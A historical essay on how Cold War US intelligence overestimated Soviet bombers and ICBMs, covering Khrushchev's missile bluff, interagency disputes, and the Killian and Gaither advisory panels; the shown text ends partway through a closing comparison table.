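On 13 July 1955, American air attachés at a flying display in Moscow counted 28 Bisons, new jet bombers that might be able to reach the United States. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many as they flew. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes how analysts turned such sightings into a forecast, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap. The analysts worked out the floor space of the Bison factory in Moscow, partly from German aerial photographs from the Second World War, and calculated how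 many aircraft an efficient plant of that size could build. They assumed that the factory ran two shifts and that the Soviets would open a second factory. In 1956 the agencies estimated that within four or five years the Soviets could have 500 bombers able to attack the United States.

CIA economists who specialized in Soviet factory markings found a flaw in the Air Force's forecast, which depended on the factory building Bisons in batches of ten. In the attachés' photographs, the planes' tail numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The economists concluded that the factory built the planes in batches of five.

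Further evidence came from the first U-2 flights, in July 1956, which photographed nine bomber bases in the western Soviet Union. Analysts found no Bisons at any of them. Kaplan gives the tail numbers, which showed how slowly the factory was working, more credit for ending the bomber gap than the photographs, which are often credited with it. He adds that the agencies dropped their large forecast only after Sputnik, when they could transfer the same fears to missiles. By February 1960 they forecast just 135 Soviet heavy bombers for the middle of that year.

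Some analysts later suspected that the Soviets had flown the same planes past the attachés twice. Nobody has confirmed this. The Air Force's arithmetic would have produced an overestimate even if each plane had flown past only once.

### Five hundred missiles

The agencies issued a special estimate of the Soviet missile program on 10 December 1957, two months after Sputnik. They concluded that the program had an extremely high priority and might be on a "crash" basis (CIA, *The Soviet ICBM Program*, 1957). They thought the Soviets would probably have up to ten prototype ICBMs ready for use sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. By their estimate, the Soviets could have 100 about a year later and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten, which meant mid-1962 at the latest.

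Before Sputnik, the agencies had expected the first ten Soviet missiles in 1960 or 1961, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), a briefing written the day after the launch.

Kaplan argues that the figure of 500 came from the bomber gap. By his account, analysts had thought the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to destroy their American targets, and when the bombers did not appear, Air Force intelligence applied the same number to missiles. The match is suggestive, but analysts with little evidence might also have chosen 500 because it is a round number.

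The agencies more or less admitted this in their 1958 estimate, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published as *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*. They moved their projected date for the first ten missiles to 1959 and kept 1961 or 1962 as the date for 500. They also wrote that they had no direct evidence that the Soviets were preparing to produce or deploy ICBMs. In a footnote, they explained that they had chosen the figures 100 and 500 arbitrarily to give some measure of Soviet capacity, not to estimate what the Soviets needed or would have.

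At least one expert thought the 1958 estimate was too cautious. *Memorandum From Briber to Killian* reports that the chemist George Kistiakowsky, who later became Eisenhower's science adviser, expected the Soviets to have closer to 100 missiles than ten by the end of 1959. The first Soviet ICBM went on duty in January 1960.

### Lower forecasts and more dissent

By the summer of 1959, the Soviets had tested fewer missiles than a crash program would need. A panel of missile experts advising the CIA had expected 30 to 40 test flights in all by July, but American sensors had detected only 25 by the time the panel met in August. The panel concluded that the program was proceeding at a "deliberate" pace.

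In February 1960 the agencies approved their next estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, in which they began to forecast what the Soviets were likely to deploy. They also counted missiles on launchers, because they had learned how much equipment and labor a launch site took. The table compares the forecasts from then on with the number of launchers the CIA later concluded the Soviets had.

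| Date of estimate | Who made the forecast | ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | ICBM launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Most agencies | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| | Army and Navy | About 140 | No separate figure |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | Most agencies | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| | Air Force | At least 120 | 550 |
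| | Army and Navy | "A few" | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | Most agencies | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |
| | Air Force | About 50 | About 250 |
| **Actual** | | **4** | **91** |

The figures for mid-1961 in the August 1960 estimate come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a CIA paper.

The February 1960 forecast of Soviet missile numbers for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. The forecast for mid-1963 was closer, at four or five times too high, mainly because the Soviets did eventually build a sizable force. Most of the agencies did not give a range for 1963 that included the true number until September 1961.

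The Air Force disagreed with the other agencies about Soviet aims as well as missile numbers. Its intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, believed that the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority" and would not settle for only enough missiles to deter an attack. The other agencies doubted that the Soviets would pay for a crash program that might not achieve such superiority.

The dispute was at its worst in August 1960, when the agencies could not agree on a forecast for *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. They instead printed three illustrative programs and recorded which agencies preferred each. They conceded that they could not positively identify any operational launch site apart from the test range.

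Army intelligence thought the others were drawing the wrong conclusion from this. It argued that much of the direct evidence consisted of "negative indications", and that dismissing it as insufficient "leads to unrealistic over-estimation". This was the best argument in the dispute, but the Army and Navy still expected about 50 launchers by mid-1961, more than 12 times the actual number. Kaplan dates their low forecasts to February 1960, when they were still predicting about 140.

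### What Khrushchev claimed

Khrushchev's bluff began with two real achievements, the long-range ICBM flight of August 1957 and Sputnik. Foreigners could confirm that the Soviets had a working rocket, but they could not see how many were being built. Khrushchev next began talking about production.

Khrushchev repeatedly claimed success in ICBM production before the Soviet Union had an operational ICBM. *Soviet Propaganda Treatment of the USSR's Strategic Rocket Capability* (1959), by the CIA's Foreign Broadcast Information Service, collected his statements. On 2 November 1957, about ten weeks after the missile's first long flight, he told a Canadian newspaper that ICBM production had "solved the problem of delivering a thermonuclear warhead". On 14 November 1958 he announced that production "has been successfully set up". At a Communist Party congress on 27 January 1959 he said that "serial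 production" had been organized, and nine days later he told the delegates that this was "not an idle boast".

The monitors noticed that Khrushchev's verbs grew stronger over time, from "set up" to "organized" to "mastered". Official Soviet translators strengthened the impression by changing "serial" production to "volume" production in English. A Soviet engineer visiting the United States had explained that serial production was a stage between making prototypes and mass production. By that definition, Khrushchev's claim might have been close to the truth even if the factory was making only a few missiles. He gave no figures in the statements the monitors collected, so American analysts had to make their own estimates.

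Soviet secrecy made the claims hard to test. The press published almost nothing about the performance of actual Soviet weapons, apart from one article in May 1958 that gave the ICBM's range and accuracy. Khrushchev proposed a kind of test in November 1957, a "peaceful rocket contest" like a shooting match, in an interview that Time reported in *Russia Shooting Match*. But a contest would have shown only that a Soviet rocket could hit a target, which few experts doubted by then.

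Some of Khrushchev's threats were real. He said in 1957 that Soviet rockets could destroy bases in Europe, Asia and Africa, and by 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles. A listener who knew about these missiles had more reason to believe his claims about ICBMs.

On 13 February 1959, Khrushchev cited Western belief in his claims as evidence for them. He told factory workers in Ryazan that some Western leaders had started to doubt him but then stopped, reasoning that if the Russians had said so, it must be true. Four months later, two CIA officials accepted as fact that the Soviets had begun mass-producing ICBMs, according to Parkinson and Potter's official history, which Bird and Bird reprint.

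In *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (1965), an early study for RAND, Horelick and Rush treated the claims as an attempt to deceive the West for political advantage. They compared what Soviet leaders threatened to do with what they could have done. It is harder to establish how much of this anyone planned. In *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981*, Mihalka notes that little direct evidence of Soviet strategic aims had emerged, so he inferred them from statements, actions and forces.

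Later testimony supports the view that Khrushchev exaggerated deliberately. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* recounts that he boasted of factories turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son Sergei asked why he exaggerated, he said that the number of missiles mattered less than whether "Americans believed in our power". The exchange is Sergei's own recollection, but it fits Khrushchev's public statements well.

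### Why the Soviets built so few

The first Soviet ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, was a poor weapon. It weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed elaborate launch facilities, and could not be left fueled for long because its propellant had to stay extremely cold. These drawbacks mattered little for satellite launches, which did not face enemy attack. The SS-6 was a good rocket, and it remained the main Soviet space booster for years.

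The agencies worked out the likely explanation in September 1961, in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. They concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few SS-6s and move quickly to a smaller missile. The smaller missile, the SS-7, used fuel that crews could store in it. But in October 1960 an SS-7 exploded at Tyuratam, killing the commander of the Soviet missile forces, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, and many others. The test range then shut down for three months, and the Soviets did not have substantial numbers of ICBMs until 1962 and 1963.

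The Soviets also cared more about targets nearer home. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), two RAND analysts, Joseph Loftus and Andrew Marshall, found that the German invasion of 1941 had inclined the Soviets to spend heavily on air defense and on missiles that could reach Europe. The Soviet ground forces, which controlled the missiles at first, had little interest in attacking another continent. American analysts estimated the medium-range force fairly well because they had much better evidence on it, including radar tracking of frequent tests. The satellite photographs of 1961 supported their estimates.

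### Why the Americans overestimated

Khrushchev's bluff cannot explain the first high forecasts. The agencies were already writing about a Soviet force of 500 missiles on 12 November 1957, ten days after he first spoke publicly of ICBM production. The bluff probably had more influence in 1959, when CIA officials accepted his claim about mass production. Yet over the next few months, while he was making his boldest claims, the agencies moved back their forecast date for 500 missiles, so his influence on the numbers was limited.

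Many readers took the forecasts of 1957 and 1958, which described what Soviet factories could build, as predictions of what they would build. Early in 1959 Neil McElroy, the Secretary of Defense, testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. His successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress in January 1960 that earlier figures had "dealt with theoretical Soviet capability" and that the new ones covered what the Soviets probably would do. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the government had changed its method. The new method was better, but Johnson had some reason to be suspicious because it produced a more comfortable answer in an election year.

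The new method left the forecasts too high because the analysts had little evidence of what the Soviets intended. They tried to calculate how many missiles the Soviets would need to destroy the bases of the Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force. The answer varied so much with the assumptions that by August 1960 they considered it unreliable. They also assumed that Soviet leaders wanted a force designed to do this. Balzer (2024) blames this on mirror-imaging, since analysts expected Soviet planners to value long-range weapons as highly as Americans did.

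If Soviet leaders had not yet decided on missile deployment in December 1957, there was no plan for a spy to steal. By August 1960, however, the decision was about two years old, and a good source could have reported it.

The memory of 1949 may have made analysts afraid of another underestimate, but there is little direct evidence of this, and the sudden change of date in December 1957 looks more like a reaction to Sputnik. Still, 1949 did influence which forecasts people trusted. Kaplan reports that Keith Brewer, the head of naval intelligence, had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb. This gave other analysts an easy reason to ignore the Navy's forecast of very few Soviet missiles, although this time the Navy was closer to the truth.

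They also suspected the Army and Navy of wanting low numbers. A large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, which the Air Force would operate, while a small Soviet force would leave more money for the other services. The Air Force gave the highest forecasts in August 1960 and in both 1961 estimates. Intelligence officers at the Strategic Air Command went further, arguing that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Contractors also had an interest in the estimates. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that built the American Atlas missile, insisted in 1958 that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests.

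Lanphier noticed that the CIA's count of Soviet missile tests contradicted the forecast that the Soviets would have 100 ICBMs a year or two later. The CIA had counted only six test flights, and in his company's experience a missile needed at least 20 before it was ready. He wrongly concluded that the error was in the CIA's count rather than in the forecast.

Self-interest explains the differences between the services better than it explains the shared error. The State Department bought no missiles, yet its analysts usually favored the high end of the range. The CIA had challenged the Air Force over the bomber gap but still predicted 150 launchers for mid-1961.

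Politicians had their own reasons to prefer high estimates. Senator Stuart Symington passed Lanphier's claims to Eisenhower, who could not tell him about the U-2. John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his presidential campaign, and said in October 1960 that the Soviets would be ahead in these "very decisive weapons of war". The Arms Control Association accuses him of consistently misrepresenting the trend, but Day argues in *Of myths and missiles* that the intelligence was still uncertain enough for Kennedy to side with the Air Force in good faith.

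The high forecasts survived mainly because nobody could look everywhere. One photograph could prove that the Soviets had an ICBM site, but proving that they had hardly any required pictures of every place where they might be. The United States made only 24 U-2 flights over the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower stopped them for 16 months for diplomatic reasons. The flights ended after 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, including Plesetsk in the north, where they were in fact deploying SS-6s.

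Even without photographs, the lack of other evidence should have lowered the forecasts sooner. CIA analysts calculated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. They could explain why no one had photographed a launch site, but less easily why a project of that size had left so few traces. Analysts probably erred mainly because they reasoned from what the Soviets could build or might need, and the lack of photographs allowed the error to last.

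### Satellites and the Gilpatric speech

CORONA, the first American photographic satellite program, returned its first usable film in August 1960, after more than a dozen attempts. That one mission covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together, though in less detail. A second successful mission in December photographed Plesetsk. By the summer of 1961, analysts had found several launch sites under construction in the satellite photographs and could compare them with the layout of the test range to learn what to look for. They could also rule out many of the sites the Air Force had suspected.

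Colonel Oleg Penkovsky of Soviet military intelligence, who was spying for the British and Americans, told them in the spring of 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to create the impression of a huge ICBM program when there was practically none. Penkovsky was a new source and nobody was yet sure he could be trusted, so his report had limited influence until the photographs supported it.

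On 21 September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. They believed they now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs. There could still be undiscovered sites elsewhere, and the Air Force still thought there were about 50 launchers. Daniel Ellsberg, then a RAND analyst, later wrote that the agencies had counted "exactly four" Soviet ICBMs against about 40 American ones. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, repeats this comparison. The CIA did later put the number of launchers at four, but the September estimate gave only the range of 10 to 25.

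Four days after the estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to spread the idea of the missile gap, reported that the Soviets had well under 50 ICBMs. On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, made the point officially. He told a business audience that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets could deliver by attacking first. The Soviet defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, accused the United States of preparing a surprise nuclear attack.

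Gilpatric spoke during a crisis over Berlin, where Khrushchev was again pressing the Western powers to leave. By revealing the true balance, the Kennedy administration made Khrushchev's threats less convincing and let him know that the Americans had found a way to see through Soviet secrecy.

### What the bluff cost

For about four years the bluff may have given the Soviet Union some protection. A country with four ICBM launchers is safer if its enemy thinks it has a hundred. But Khrushchev gained little when he tried to use his supposed strength. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to accept his terms on Berlin, and they let the deadline pass without accepting.

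Meanwhile the United States was building real missiles. According to Bird and Bird, the Soviet successes of 1957 led it to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programs. It eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, a second-generation ICBM, and Gresham reports that the head of the Strategic Air Command had wanted 10,000. Khrushchev's boasts were only part of the reason, since the Americans had been developing ICBMs before Sputnik and Kennedy kept adding to the force after he knew there was no missile gap. Still, Thomas Schelling complained that the Soviets should have foreseen how their publicity would shape American forces, and his complaint applies well here.

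Once the Americans had exposed the bluff, Khrushchev needed another way to threaten the United States. A later CIA study treated his missile claims as one of several substitutes for a crash ICBM program, including very large nuclear tests and the deployment of missiles to Cuba in 1962. This is the CIA's interpretation, but it fits the makeup of the Soviet arsenal, which had hundreds of medium-range missiles and only a few dozen that could cross an ocean.

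## Outside scientific panels: Killian and Gaither

President Eisenhower was dissatisfied with his agencies' estimates of Soviet strength, so he sought help from outside the government. A panel under James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported in February 1955 on how to guard against surprise attack, and it helped the United States get its first good photographs of Soviet bases. A committee under Rowan Gaither, a lawyer with leading positions at RAND and the Ford Foundation, reported in November 1957, a month after Sputnik, and warned of a Soviet missile force that turned out to be tiny.

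The armed forces had used such groups before. Physics Today's *Scientists, security, and lessons from the Cold War* describes the "Summer Studies", in which outside scientists examined whole defense problems instead of single weapons. In early 1952 a similar group, code-named Beacon Hill, toured air bases and companies to find better ways to observe the Soviet Union. It proposed an "invisible" airship, nearly flat and tinted blue, that would cruise along the Soviet border at 90,000 feet. More practically, it recommended an aircraft that could fly over Soviet territory with little chance of interception. According to the CIA's 1992 history of the U-2, the Air Force did not begin to act on the group's ideas until the summer of 1953.

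### The Killian panel

In 1954 Eisenhower told the Office of Defense Mobilization's Science Advisory Committee that he wanted a closer look at American defense technology. The scientists proposed to study three subjects: the ability to strike the Soviet Union, the defense of North America, and intelligence. Killian recruited 42 scientists and engineers and gave each subject to a separate group. They held 307 meetings with defense and intelligence organizations between September 1954 and February 1955. MIT AeroAstro's *How MIT's 10th president shaped the Cold War* reports that they had unrestricted access to every defense plan and project.

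The Technological Capabilities Panel, as officials called the group, divided the coming years into four periods:

| Period | Approximate date | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1955 | The United States has a clear advantage in attack but is very vulnerable to surprise |
| II | From 1956 or 1957 | The American advantage is larger, and the country is somewhat less vulnerable |
| III | By 1960 | The advantage is smaller, but the United States can better anticipate an attack |
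| IV | Within a decade | An attack by either side would destroy both |

The panel wanted the United States to develop new technology fast enough to stay in Periods II and III for as long as possible.

These dates depended on the official estimates of Soviet forces, which the panel assumed were correct. In August 1955 the members responsible for the timetable told the National Security Council that Period II might end closer to the end of 1958 than to 1960. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 257th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) attributes the change to recent intelligence that showed an improvement in Soviet delivery forces but not in Soviet nuclear weapons. This intelligence probably included the Moscow air display three weeks earlier, which started fears of a bomber gap. The improvement in delivery forces was partly imaginary. That November the Soviets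 tested their first two-stage hydrogen bomb, which the scientists had no warning of.

Their main recommendations were these:

- The National Security Council should treat the Air Force's ICBM program as an effort "of highest priority", in words quoted by the Air Force Historical Foundation.
- The United States should also develop a missile with a range of about 1,500 miles.
- The Air Force should make its bombers less vulnerable on the ground, and the government should improve its warning of an attack.
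- The intelligence agencies should use advanced science to collect more "hard facts".
- Engineers should start on very small satellites at once and build large surveillance satellites when ICBM rockets were ready to lift them.

Eisenhower and the council heard the panel's report on 17 March 1955 and asked the agencies to reply by about mid-May. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 241st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) shows that Killian and Edwin Land, the founder of Polaroid, gave a separate briefing on intelligence in the president's office that day. In August, Eisenhower told the council that he wanted a few missiles as a threat, "not 1000 or more". If each side could fire a thousand a day at the other, he said, he personally would want to "take off for the Argentine". He still gave the ICBM top priority in September.

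The CIA's reply appears in the State Department's *Central Intelligence Agency Comments on the Report of the Technological Capabilities Panel*. The panel had asked for more facts partly to reduce the danger of "gross overestimation or gross under-estimation of the threat", which was balanced advice at a time when critics of intelligence still had the missed atomic bomb in mind. The CIA agreed, and set up a permanent scientific advisory board of mostly former panel members.

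The panel also worried about hoaxes. It recommended an estimate of how well the United States had kept its best collection methods secret, because an enemy who knew about them could feed them false information. The CIA admitted that it had never prepared a comprehensive estimate of Soviet deception and promised a study. Such a study might not have helped against Khrushchev's missile bluff, since he made his claims in public and did not need to manipulate a secret source.

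The panel expected little from spies inside the Soviet Union, where police and informers made spying very hard. It still proposed a long-term investment in agents elsewhere who might eventually provide high-level information. The CIA thought this would take about 10 percent more case officers, the staff who recruit and run agents.

### Land's group and the U-2

Land led the panel's intelligence group. He insisted that any committee he joined be small enough to fit into a taxicab, and this one had five members. He later told Killian that when they interviewed the generals and admirals in charge of intelligence, they would "come away worried" because the officers could not answer their questions.

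The aircraft that became the U-2 already existed on paper. In March 1954 Kelly Johnson, an aircraft designer at Lockheed, had proposed to the Air Force a jet with the fuselage of a fighter and the long, narrow wings of a glider. To save weight, he designed it to withstand less than half the stress that military rules required. It would fly at just over 70,000 feet and carry 600 pounds of sensors.

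General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, walked out of a briefing on the plane and said he was not interested in an aircraft without wheels or guns. The Air Force rejected the design in June because it was unusual and had only one engine, and because the service had already committed to modifying an existing bomber for the job. Air Force engineers also objected to Johnson's choice of an unproven jet engine and to the lack of normal landing gear. These objections had some merit, and Lockheed later changed both features.

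Trevor Gardner, a civilian official in the Air Force, had meanwhile taken the idea to Philip Strong of the CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence. Strong told Richard Bissell, who advised him to consult leading scientists and then forgot about the plane while helping plan a coup in Guatemala. Allen Dulles, the agency's director, was not enthusiastic either. People who knew him thought he preferred spies to machines and did not want the CIA to take over military projects.

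On 5 November 1954 Land sent Dulles a memorandum on behalf of his group, urging the CIA to develop the plane. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, gives its title as "A Unique Opportunity for Comprehensive Intelligence". Land and Killian also took the proposal to Eisenhower, who agreed on condition that they keep the project out of the Defense Department's bureaucracy and the rivalry between the services. He had them leave it out of the panel's written report to keep it secret.

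With the president's support, Dulles set up a project to build the plane. Lockheed made 20 aircraft for about $19 million, according to the National Security Archive, and the CIA paid from funds with almost no outside accounting. A U-2 first flew over the Soviet Union 20 months after Land's letter.

Land's group could judge whether a design that the Air Force had turned down would work, and its members could take their opinion directly to the president. Dulles might otherwise have left the matter to the Air Force. The group had not designed the plane or come up with the idea of high-altitude photography, which Beacon Hill had recommended when Land was a member.

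The U-2 probably did more to reduce technological surprise than any of the panel's forecasts, although it flew too rarely to disprove the missile gap.

### From shelters to national strategy

In 1957 the Federal Civil Defense Administration was asking for a national shelter program. On 4 April the National Security Council ordered a study of how best to protect civilians in a nuclear war. The study was to compare "active" defenses, such as anti-aircraft missiles, with "passive" ones, such as shelters. The council also asked for it to cover the deterrent value of American bombers and missiles, and the political and economic effects of any large change in defense programs.

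The second request gave the committee room to write about almost any part of defense policy. The Security Resources Panel (1957), to use the committee's official name, reached national strategy in a few steps:

- Existing air defenses would not reliably protect civilians, and existing civil defense would hardly protect them at all.
- Civilians therefore depended mainly on the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American bomber force, to deter an attack.
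- The Soviets might destroy SAC on the ground if they attacked without warning.
- Protecting the bombers and building missiles would therefore do more for civilians than building shelters.

This reasoning was sound within its limits, because preventing an attack protects a city better than shelters do. But it made the answer depend heavily on how soon the Soviets could destroy SAC, and the committee had no new way to find that out.

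More than 90 people took part in the Gaither study, and many of them were not scientists. They included economists, bankers, a life insurance executive and Paul Nitze, who had directed the drafting of NSC 68 in 1950. Gaither fell ill in September, and two businessmen, Robert Sprague and William Foster, took charge. Sprague had consulted for Killian's panel, and several of its members also took part in the new study.

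The outside experts were not always disinterested. Some worked for companies that made weapons, including Boeing, Lockheed, Hughes and Raytheon. One working-group head came from Bell Telephone Laboratories, which had designed the Nike anti-aircraft missile, and the committee recommended putting an improved Nike at bomber bases. The recommendation does not prove that self-interest decided it, since Bell's engineers also knew the missile better than most people.

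### The forecast and the bill

The committee wrote that the Soviets had probably overtaken the United States in ICBM development. It expected them to have a "significant" ICBM force with megaton warheads by 1959, when the United States would probably have no comparable force. It warned that from then until 1961 or 1962, a missile attack might destroy nearly all of SAC's bombers and leave the country open to a second attack by Soviet bombers. The committee did not say how many missiles the Soviets would have, so its forecast was hard to test precisely.

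Part of the committee's evidence was that the Soviets were building few long-range bombers and could not refuel many of their medium bombers in the air. The committee inferred that they were probably shifting much of their effort to long-range missiles. This made it more afraid of missiles, although the same evidence should have eased American fears of bombers. The inference was partly right, but the missiles the Soviets built in large numbers could reach Europe but not the United States.

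The committee proposed to spend $44.2 billion over five years, on top of a defense budget of $38 billion a year. The additional cost would peak at $11.9 billion in 1961, nearly a third more than the existing budget. The proposal had two parts:

| Priority | Main measures | Cost, 1959–1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Keep bombers ready to take off at short notice, disperse and shelter them, improve warning, build more missiles | $19.1 billion |
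| Somewhat lower | Fallout shelters, better air defense, missile defense for cities | $25.1 billion |

In the first part, the committee wanted to raise the planned initial force from 80 to 600 ICBMs and from 60 to 240 shorter-range missiles. It also wanted about three times as many submarines armed with the new Polaris missile.

Fallout shelters apparently accounted for most of the second part. The committee estimated their total cost at about $25 billion. It calculated that a medium-sized attack would kill or injure about half the population without shelters, and that shelters would prevent nearly half of those casualties.

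### The leak and Eisenhower's response

The committee presented its conclusions to the National Security Council on 7 November 1957. On 20 December the journalist Chalmers Roberts described the secret report in the *Washington Post*. Eisenhower refused to release the text, which stayed secret until 1973. Readers learned that a distinguished committee thought the country was in great danger, but they could not check its evidence. Critics of the administration could therefore cite the report without its evidence being tested, and officials could not easily answer them without revealing more of it.

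Eisenhower accepted some of the military proposals. In January 1958 he asked Congress for an additional $1.3 billion or so, mainly to build missiles and warning radar and to disperse bombers. He rejected the national shelter program and most of the proposed increase in spending. His earlier remarks about missiles may explain why a plan for 600 ICBMs did not appeal to him, and he had also chosen a measured response to Sputnik.

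A foreword to *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976), the congressional Joint Committee on Defense Production's edition of the report, states that Eisenhower did not endorse the recommendations and that they had little immediate effect beyond a slight rise in defense spending. That is a little too dismissive, given the January request. But it is hard to say how much of the request came from Gaither's committee, because the Air Force had already planned to put bombers on alert and Sputnik alone would have created pressure to spend more. The Kennedy administration later expanded many of the weapons programs the committee had favored, but Congress would not pay for large numbers of shelters.

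### The case for protecting the bombers

Gaither's defenders can point out that SAC was vulnerable whether or not the Soviets had ICBMs. A surprise attack could have destroyed many of its bombers because they were parked at a limited number of bases. RAND had studied this problem for years, first at overseas bases, which were then the weakest point, and later at bases in the United States. Killian's panel had raised it in 1955, and the National Security Council had agreed that SAC's security was vital.

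The committee treated a surprise attack by Soviet bombers as a present danger and a missile attack as a danger for late 1959. Many of its proposals would have helped against both. It wanted up to 500 bombers able to take off before an attack arrived and eventually a reaction time of 7 to 22 minutes. Submarines were also a good investment because the Soviets would have had trouble finding them no matter how many missiles they had.

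The proposal for 600 ICBMs depended much more on the forecast, because the committee justified it as a way to match an expected Soviet force. If the Soviets had only a few missiles, American missiles could still deter them, but there was less reason to hurry. The committee would have made a stronger case if it had separated the measures worth taking in any event from those that made sense only if its forecast was right.

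The 1976 foreword calls the committee's view of Soviet strength "unduly alarmist" and blames simple projections of current trends. This criticism is fair for the missile forecast, but the foreword also served as an argument against the civil defense plans and weapons spending of the 1970s. It claims that the committee entirely neglected arms control. The committee proposed no way to reach a dependable agreement on limiting arms, but it did write that its timetable showed the great importance of trying to reach one.

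### How the methods compared

Both groups took a problem from the president or his council and interpreted it broadly. Killian's scientists helped choose their three subjects, and their most useful decision proved to be including intelligence. Gaither's committee started with a narrower question and expanded it into a program for most of the defense budget.

Both panels had excellent access to secrets. Land's group used it to question intelligence officers and look for a better way to collect evidence. Gaither's committee decided early that it "would not try for invention" and would review existing studies instead. Its members examined the assumptions behind those studies and questioned the people who wrote them, but they took their figures for Soviet forces from the intelligence agencies. Their agreement with the agencies was therefore not independent support for the missile forecast.

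Both timetables compared what the two countries could do to each other, so they were mostly about capability. Gaither's committee also made an assumption about intention, writing that it had found no evidence to "refute the conclusion that USSR intentions are expansionist". This was an easy test to pass, because a lack of contrary evidence is not proof. Even an expansionist country might not want to spend its money on ICBMs. If the committee had asked what the Soviets were likely to buy, it might have given more weight to their interest in targets in Europe.

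The committee complained of "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities and urged the government to use every available means of collecting more, "even if some risks have to be taken". It probably had U-2 flights in mind, since Bissell, who ran the program, was one of its project members. Yet it also wrote in the report that the evidence "clearly indicates" a growing threat. Its doubts about the evidence should have made that forecast more tentative.

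Neither group was good at predicting dates:

| Group | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Killian | The American advantage would be smaller by 1960 | The United States was well ahead in ICBMs in 1961 |
| Killian | Each side could destroy the other within about a decade | Roughly right, since the Soviets built a large ICBM force later in the 1960s |
| Gaither | A significant Soviet ICBM force by 1959 | The first Soviet ICBM went on duty in January 1960, and there were four launchers in mid-1961 |
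| Gaither | Anti-aircraft missiles, if modified, could fully protect SAC bases from ICBMs by 1962 | The United States built no such defense |
| Gaither | Second-generation solid-fuel missiles would enter production after 1970 | The American Minuteman entered service in 1962 |

Technology is hard to forecast even when nobody is hiding it from the forecasters. The Minuteman forecast was wrong by at least eight years, although it concerned an American weapon and the committee included people from missile companies.

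A later group of scientists was more cautious about missile defense. Killian, who was by then working in the White House, reported to Eisenhower in *Notes by Killian for Presentation to the President* that Nike-Zeus, a planned anti-missile system, could not help protect the American striking force before 1964 or 1965.

### Science advice and intelligence after Sputnik

The Eisenhower Library's *Office of Special Assistant for Science and Technology* reports that Eisenhower created the office on 3 November 1957 and put Killian in charge of it. Later that month Eisenhower moved the Science Advisory Committee into the White House, where it became the President's Science Advisory Committee. Scientists could now advise him without waiting for a special study. MIT AeroAstro reports that Killian met with Eisenhower almost daily.

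Regular access did not guarantee good forecasts. In 1958, George Kistiakowsky, who succeeded Killian in July 1959, expected a faster Soviet missile buildup than the intelligence agencies did. Scientists could judge whether a rocket would work, but they could not infer from that how many the Soviet government would buy.

In February 1958 the Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to manage space projects, missile defense and other advanced research that the services were fighting over. The physicist Herbert York, who had taken part in Gaither's study, became its chief scientist. The agency, now called DARPA, describes its purpose as preventing technological surprise, which it was meant to do mainly by developing new technology before an adversary could. This approach suited the problem Sputnik had exposed, because American intelligence had foreseen a Soviet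 satellite but the government had chosen a slower program.

The same month, Eisenhower approved CORONA, the photographic satellite program. Killian and Land had pressed for it, and Bissell ran it for the CIA in partnership with the Air Force, much as he had run the U-2. In 1955, Killian's panel had thought that a large surveillance satellite would have to wait for an ICBM rocket. CORONA used a smaller rocket based on Thor, one of the shorter-range missiles developed after the panel's report, and returned its film to Earth in a capsule.

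## Whether the surprises could have been avoided

At the time, American analysts could have corrected some of their errors about Soviet weapons, but other errors concerned things nobody yet knew. Some scholars of intelligence think large failures are inevitable however well analysts work. These scholars have mostly studied surprise attacks, so their conclusions may not hold for weapons programs.

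### The record from 1949 to 1964

The table compares the main cases and adds the first Chinese atomic test, which the American government announced before it happened.

| Event | Official estimate | Outcome | Error | Who was surprised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Soviet atomic test | Most likely mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest (August 1949) | 29 August 1949 | Nearly four years too late | The agencies, most officials and the public |
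| First Soviet thermonuclear test | "No evidence" of a weapon, but tests of thermonuclear reactions possible by mid-1953 (June 1953) | 12 August 1953 | Small | Readers who remembered only "no evidence" |
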